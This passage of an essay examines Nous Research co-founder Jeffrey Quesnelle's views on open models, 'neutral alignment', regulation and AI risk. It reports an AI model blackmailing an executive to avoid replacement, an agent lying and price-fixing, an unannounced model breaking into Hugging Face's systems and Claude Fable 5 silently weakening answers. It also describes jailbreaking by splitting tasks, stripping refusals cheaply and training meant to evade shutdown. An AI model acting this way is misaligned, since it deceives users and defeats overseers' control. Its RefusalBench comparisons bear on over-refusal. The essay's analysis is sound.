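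**Large companies linking their data centers.** The same conversation included a prediction that centralized companies would also link several data centers, treating each as a node in a network. This was right, but Google had already done it for the first Gemini. OpenAI said it trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centers, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it was joining sites in Wisconsin and Georgia into what it called an AI superfactory. Microsoft's sites use dedicated fiber, so they don't need DisTrO's extreme compression. This complicates the Llama 4 argument, because methods for joining distant GPUs favor whoever has the most GPUs, and large companies have more than the community does.

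In October 2025 Quesnelle told TWiT that Nous had built Psyche "so we can sort of be at table stakes for training frontier models", and spoke of needing 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs. He was stating a goal and gave no date, so it would be unfair to count this as a failed forecast. But Psyche hasn't reached that goal, and by May 2026 Quesnelle was speaking of distributed training in the past tense.

**Hermes 5 on Nous's own base model.** Quesnelle said on the same program that Nous had to control the whole process from pre-training onwards so that it no longer relied on a "mega corporation" for a foundation. Laporte asked whether that would be Hermes 5, and Quesnelle replied, "We're working on it. Yep." His reply was more a plan than a promise, and Nous doesn't appear to have released a Hermes 5. The next Hermes model, 4.3, was built on a ByteDance base model.

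### Having to be the best

Quesnelle told TWiT that the philosophy behind open AI "alone will not get us to where we want to be." He said open models also had to be the most capable, because most people choose whatever is best most of the time. His example was Linux, which began with a philosophy and then became the best at what it did. He wanted to arrange incentives so that openness would be the natural result.

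Open models haven't won by this standard, since the best models in December 2026 are closed, but open models have probably gained ground. According to Video Highlight, one of the guests put their lag at about a year in 2024. The best open-weight models are now some months behind.

Quesnelle hoped to catch up without the money through what he called "thousand x hacks". He told Practical AI that large companies were growing so fast that they could "throw dumb money" at problems, leaving big savings for anyone who thought harder. DeepSeek's elevenfold saving over Meta is a good, though much smaller, example. Nous's best-known saving, by contrast, is in the data GPUs exchange. It makes cheaper connections usable but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so even a true thousandfold cut in traffic wouldn't make training a thousand times cheaper.

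Publishing the methods behind such savings also limits the advantage they give. A company with 100,000 GPUs can adopt them as easily as Nous can, and then train a still larger model. Sharing does lower the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability, which is enough if people only need a model that can do their work.

Quesnelle had moved toward that position by 2026. In May he said that a worse model with a better harness could beat a better model with a worse one. On June 10 he returned to Intelligent Machines for episode 874. According to *What Makes Hermes Agent Stand Out?*, TWiT's AI-written, human-reviewed summary, he explained that smaller, private models can handle most everyday work if the software around them is well designed. If so, Nous could succeed without training a frontier model, and Psyche is much less important than it was to the Llama 4 argument.

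### Nvidia in place of Meta

Quesnelle now looks to Nvidia to do what Meta once did. He told Practical AI in May 2026 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had committed "something like" $20 billion over several years to open Western models, and called this a "potential game changer". His figure was slightly low. Wired had reported in March, citing a financial filing, that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion over five years.

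Quesnelle trusts Nvidia more than Meta because Nvidia benefits whenever anyone runs a model on its chips, whoever made the model. "The house always wins," he said. Llama, by his account, depended largely on Zuckerberg's personal wishes. Nvidia's commercial interest is a stronger basis for trust than goodwill, but it lasts only as long as open models help sell its chips.

Nvidia also releases more with its models than Meta does. It lists the weights, data, recipe and evaluations of its Nemotron 3 models as open, so other developers would have far more to work from if Nvidia stopped releasing open models.

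In March 2026 Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies that would jointly develop an open model (NVIDIA, 2026). Nous wasn't among the first members but has since joined, as has Prime Intellect. The coalition trains its models on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's cloud service. So two of the companies that did most to show that training could work over the internet are now helping to build a model on one supplier's infrastructure. TWiT presents Nous's membership as a way to keep powerful open models available. Nvidia has also invested in Nous, so it is no longer a neutral party to the company.

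### Licenses and SB 1047

Quesnelle told Practical AI that the work on distributed training was partly a response to the possibility that people would try to outlaw even the use of open-source AI. He has also suggested that a California bill could have outlawed it. The bill appears as "1071" in a transcript of his remarks, but he evidently meant SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024.

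SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train such a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, two days after a16z posted its interview with Quesnelle and Peng. He objected that it applied only to the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

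The bill would not have outlawed open-source AI. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and every run in the table above fall below its threshold. But the bill could have discouraged companies from opening larger models, because a developer would have stayed responsible for most modified copies of its model even though it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require a license.

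Quesnelle's remark about data centers was less specific. He told TWiT that "a year, some amount of time from now", every one of them "could potentially need a license". Almost 14 months later, no US law requires this. But Congress has moved toward tighter control of the models themselves. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, though none has become law. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

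That would effectively be a license, and DisTrO would offer little protection against it. Spreading a training run over many sites might get around a rule about data centers, but whoever published the finished model would still need approval.

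## User control, open release and the risks Quesnelle fears

Aligning a model means training it to behave as someone intends, and people disagree about who that should be. Quesnelle thinks it should be the user. When Laporte asked him in October 2025 what "neutrally aligned" means, he replied that it "really just means aligned to you" (TWiT). The term is at least a year older. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium (2024) calls Hermes 3 "neutrally-aligned", writes that there is no "latent thoughtcrime" for Hermes, and contrasts it with commercial models that sometimes refuse requests for ethical reasons.

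Users direct Hermes mainly through the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play. Other companies' models also follow system prompts, but only within limits the company sets. Quesnelle said Nous puts a huge amount of its research into making Hermes follow system prompts exactly, largely through training on role play. If the prompt describes a "crazy bleeding heart liberal who lives in Berkeley", Hermes should answer from that point of view, and it should be just as able to take any other.

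### How Nous trains Hermes to take direction

Quesnelle told Laporte that Nous trains Hermes on "thousands" of curated system prompts, then raised the figure to "millions". *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which Quesnelle co-wrote, describes a training set of about 5 million examples, so "millions" could be right only if a large share of them had their own system prompt.

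AI models wrote most of the examples. Quesnelle said that the makers of early ChatGPT had paid people in Kenya to label data, which was extremely expensive, so Nous used existing models instead. In the main method, a model rewrites a passage from the web as another kind of text, such as a Wikipedia article as a rap song. A model then writes a task based on the result, and another model answers it. A judge, always a different model from the one that answered, grades the answer on qualities such as coherence, relevance and tone. Answers that fail go back for revision, and Nous discards those that keep failing. For some tasks, Nous also invents users, such as one who complains in lower case about a broken dashboard for tracking disease on poultry farms.

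During training, only the model's reply counts toward its error:

error = −Σ log *p*(next token of the reply | system prompt, conversation, reply so far)

When the voice of the replies changes with the system prompt, the model can reduce its error only by using the prompt. If every reply had the same voice, the model could learn that voice and ignore the prompt.

### Is a model that can play anyone neutral?

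An "uncensored" model has usually been trained not to refuse requests. Neutral alignment is broader, since a user can also ask for strictness. A school could tell Hermes to avoid violent subjects, and Hermes should comply. Hermes isn't quite "guardrail-free", although the a16z page by Peng and colleagues calls it that. Teknium and colleagues tested Hermes 4 on RefusalBench, a set of requests that models often refuse. The largest version scored 57%, compared with about 18% for GPT-4o and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4, with higher scores mostly meaning fewer refusals. But Nous, rather than the user, set sensible exceptions for three of the 32 categories, covering harm to children, human trafficking and self-harm, where a model earned points for refusing.

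Quesnelle also doesn't want a model with the opposite politics. Laporte said that Elon Musk had set out to free Grok and had in effect tilted it to the right. Quesnelle agreed that "putting a negative sign in front of something else" doesn't make a model free, since the model still has its maker's slant, whether left or right.

Unlike Grok, Hermes can play any character, but "steerable" would describe it better than "neutral". Even without a system prompt, its responses show a certain manner and some opinions. These come partly from the base model, partly from the models that generated Nous's data, including DeepSeek's R1, and partly from the judges' standard for good tone.

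When a company builds an app on Hermes, the company steers the model by writing the system prompt, which the person using the app may never see. Quesnelle told Laporte that he fears AI that captures people's attention and sells it. A model that follows system prompts exactly would do that very well for any advertiser who instructed it to.

Hermes Agent weakens the link further. Quesnelle said in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 874 transcript* (2026) that, as of June 2026, Nous had no model of its own suited to the agent. Users therefore ran the agent on other companies' models, which came with those companies' choices about values. Quesnelle himself mostly used Claude Opus 4.8.

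### Molotov cocktails and the printing press

Laporte said that a model aligned to its user sounded like the place to go to learn how to make a Molotov cocktail. "Google's the place to go," Quesnelle replied. He argued that the knowledge is already available, so Hermes adds nothing. He said a small class of people once kept power over everyone else by controlling information, until the printing press spread it. More people probably learned to make Molotov cocktails because of printing, he said, but he didn't think the press was "a net negative for humanity". He called this a free speech argument.

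He is right about Molotov cocktails, which are simple enough that a search engine is as useful as asking a model. The argument is weaker for long, difficult tasks, where fitting the facts together and working out what went wrong are harder than finding the facts. A model can help with these harder parts because, unlike a printed book, it can answer questions about a failed attempt.

Experiments testing whether AI helps people develop biological weapons have had mixed results. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring one. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet, even though the relevant facts were public. But writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. In February 2026 the research group Active Site published a trial in which 153 novices attempted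 laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Both trials used models from 2025 or earlier, so they may understate what current models can do.

The best defense of open release is a more careful version of Quesnelle's "already public" reply. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should measure marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds to what people can already do with search engines and closed models. For many requests, the added harm is probably very small. But it can change as models improve, while Quesnelle's reply would justify releasing a model of any ability.

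Free speech is a good argument against a company steering a model's opinions, but Laporte asked about practical help. A company could leave politics to the user and still refuse to help build weapons. Nous already makes a similar distinction with its three exceptions on RefusalBench.

### Guardrails and the Linux comparison

Jeff Jarvis, who has written a book about Gutenberg's legacy, liked the printing press comparison. He added that guardrails give people "a false sense of security", because nobody can predict every use of a general machine. Quesnelle conceded that it's an open question whether people will really be able to control AI in the long run. For now, he saw two choices. Companies could work behind closed doors and say "trust me bro", or everyone could do the research in the open, as with Linux. Anyone can read Linux's source code, and he considers that the best way to get a secure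 system.

Jarvis has a point about guardrails. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations. They got past its guardrails by posing as security testers and splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks. But Anthropic noticed the misuse, banned the accounts and warned the victims. When people run a model on their own computers, no company can see how they use it.

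The Linux comparison has a more basic problem. Openness makes Linux safer because people find flaws, maintainers fix them, and users install the fixes to protect themselves. But if a model's flaw is that it helps criminals, the criminals would have to install the fix themselves. Nous can publish a safer Hermes, but it can't recall the old one. The comparison works better for dangers to the user, such as a hidden bias or a back door, because outside researchers can test an open model for these and its users have good reason to switch to a better version.

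Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's refusals. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Keeping dangerous material out of pre-training is a sturdier safeguard. In August 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, reported that models trained this way withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats. The models could still use such text if someone put it in the prompt, and an agent that browses the web could fetch it. Nous might not want this safeguard. Habibian said its position was that a model should be free to learn everything, and Quesnelle didn't correct him.

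So far, the clearest harm from open models involves images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, confirmed 1,286 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2025, up from two a year earlier, and said offenders were adapting freely available models. There is less evidence of harm from open language models like Hermes. In August 2025 the security company ESET said it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which used an open-weight OpenAI model, but it turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. The shortage of cases is somewhat reassuring, though investigators are least likely to see misuse of models that people run on their own computers.

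Defenders of open release have a reasonable answer to the recall problem, which is to test how dangerous a model could be made before publishing it. OpenAI did this with that same family of open models. It fine-tuned the larger one to be dangerous in biology and hacking, and found that it was still less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model and added little to what other open models could do.

### "The cat's out of the bag"

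According to the transcript on Habibian's website, Quesnelle told Habibian in March 2025 that it no longer matters whether anyone should have created AI, because AI is matrix multiplication and "the cat's out of the bag". He said society can either lock the technology up and hope that whoever holds it is friendly, or do "what America did with firearms" and give everyone the same tools. He raised an objection himself, asking whether everyone should have atomic bombs, and answered "I don't know". But he said that nobody can control matrix multiplication, whereas governments can control the physical materials needed for a bomb.

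Firearms are an odd choice for a safety argument, since the US has far more gun deaths per person than other rich countries. Equal access protects people only if defense keeps up with attack. And a frontier model does need physical materials. It takes tens of thousands of scarce chips, which Nous itself couldn't get.

To address near-term misuse, Quesnelle proposed what he called the dog rule: "If your dog bites somebody, you're responsible." Anyone who deployed an AI would be liable for what it did, and so would want to make it safe. This is the most practical safety proposal in his interviews, and it suits neutral alignment because the person who gives the AI its orders is also responsible for what it does. But it depends on finding that person, and Quesnelle accepted that the authorities would have to track down whoever was behind a rogue AI, as they do with other criminals. Liability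 does much less to deter attackers who are anonymous, abroad or indifferent to being caught.

Many proposals for overseeing AI rely on the fact that a frontier training run needs many chips in a large data center, which is hard to hide and easy to switch off. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that training across many sites could undermine this kind of oversight. Developers could split up their computing to stay below regulatory thresholds, more groups could acquire powerful models, and governments would find training runs harder to detect or shut down.

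Part of Quesnelle's aim is to make AI hard to shut down. He told Habibian he wanted AI that "exists nowhere and therefore can't be shut down or taken away". Kryś and colleagues see benefits in decentralized AI, which could reduce harmful concentrations of power and allow training on private data that owners won't share. They also expect export controls on chips to remain effective. For now the risk is modest, because decentralized training runs are still far smaller than frontier ones. Nous isn't currently adding to that risk either. When Paris Martineau asked Quesnelle in June 2026 about Nous's work on the Solana blockchain, he said "we're not working on it right now".

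### "Not a doomer"

When Laporte asked whether AI was dangerous to humanity, Quesnelle said he was "not a doomer", or perhaps one "in a completely different direction". He dismissed as science fiction the well-known story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the universe into them. He fears instead that AI will isolate people, trap them in echo chambers and leave them understanding one another less. Quesnelle, a devout Catholic, said that people are making a tool to better themselves, not "an alien God to worship".

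TWiT's AI-written summary of its interview with Quesnelle, *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, says he suggested that the biggest threat is a "tiny elite" controlling what billions of people see and hear. He didn't say that in the interview, but he has said similar things elsewhere. In January 2026, Real Vision described his mission as keeping nation-states from controlling AI through a few companies. He told Habibian that whoever first builds AI that can improve itself would have the kind of advantage the US had when it was the only country with atomic weapons.

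Some evidence supports his social fears. In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT tended to be lonelier, though loneliness may have led them to use it more. A month later OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Neutral alignment could make this worse, since anyone can tell Hermes to share their politics and never argue. Quesnelle hopes AI will help people become better versions of themselves, but a model that follows instructions exactly will do this only for people who ask it to.

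He had been less dismissive of rogue AI in March 2025, when he told Habibian he was "still undecided" about superintelligence. He said people might be unable to unplug it because, if it were smarter than everyone, it would have foreseen the attempt. He expected things to turn out well, but said this came from his faith and that he would worry more if he were a materialist.

Later tests have given reasons to worry that don't depend on superintelligence. In June 2025 Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs to avoid being replaced. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending business and told it to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund that it never sent, lied to suppliers and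 fixed prices with competitors.

A case outside the laboratory may be more serious. At the start of TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 880 transcript*, from July 2026, Laporte says Hugging Face reported that an unannounced OpenAI model had autonomously broken into Hugging Face's systems. Whether that was misalignment depends on what OpenAI had told the model to do.

The vending test is the most awkward for Quesnelle, because the model harmed other people while pursuing the goal its user gave it. Even a model perfectly aligned to its user may still need to consider other people's interests.

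### Fable and the "AI underclass"

Quesnelle distrusts companies that warn about AI while building it. He told Habibian that Anthropic's chief executive always seemed to conclude that AI was so dangerous he should be the one to decide who worked on it. Quesnelle would find safety concerns more believable from someone willing to outlaw AI and see the companies' shares go to zero. Many people outside the companies hold a position close to that. In October 2025, tens of thousands, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

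His suspicions seemed justified in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. If a user asked about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, Fable openly passed the request to a weaker model. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that if the model detected work on frontier AI development, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. The day after the release, Quesnelle returned to Intelligent Machines and said Anthropic would "literally inject a dumb vector" into the model. His description was crude but close, since the methods that Willison (2026) quotes from Anthropic include steering vectors, sets of numbers added to a model's internal state to push its behavior in a chosen direction.

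Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. According to *AI Waves 13*, Quesnelle and his co-founder Karan Malhotra replied that those affected were the "critical outlier people that move mountains". Quesnelle told TWiT that Anthropic's real motive was competition, since it could still use the full model for its own research. He accused the company of benefiting from open science and then denying others the same benefit.

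Quesnelle was right about the secrecy. Goldman reported that even safety experts who usually side with Anthropic objected, and the company apologized on the day of Quesnelle's interview and said it would make the limits visible. Lambert argues in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that silently manipulating users is itself a form of misalignment.

Anthropic's motive is harder to judge. Willison found the company's justification, which mentioned recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI), "pretty science-fiction". But Quesnelle said in the same interview that Nous had built Hermes Agent to try to start such a loop. Anthropic could sincerely worry about that loop and also profit from slowing its rivals. Quesnelle also called the company's earlier refusal to release Mythos, the model class that includes Fable, "security theater", though he called Mythos the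 best AI on the planet. Anthropic had cited Mythos's ability to find software vulnerabilities, and Quesnelle offered no evidence that the company had exaggerated that ability.

His worry about access went beyond Fable's hidden limits. While discussing Pope Leo's encyclical on AI, he warned of a "permanent AI underclass" without access to the top models. He acknowledged the phrase was a Twitter joke, but said only well-funded businesses could afford to use frontier models heavily every day.

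Even paying customers can lose access to a company's model. Palazzolo reports in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* that developers who had built apps on Fable 5 felt burned when it was withdrawn soon after its release, and that interest in open models was growing. *Open platforms beat power plays*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the US government and Anthropic both showed within two weeks that they could control who uses frontier models. This is the best evidence for Quesnelle's fear of control by a few companies and states, and open weights do protect against it, since nobody can take back a model that developers have already downloaded. But Nous itself wasn't independent of those companies. It had added Fable to its subscription service the day before the interview, and Quesnelle said he was asking himself whether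 he wanted to keep supporting companies like Anthropic.
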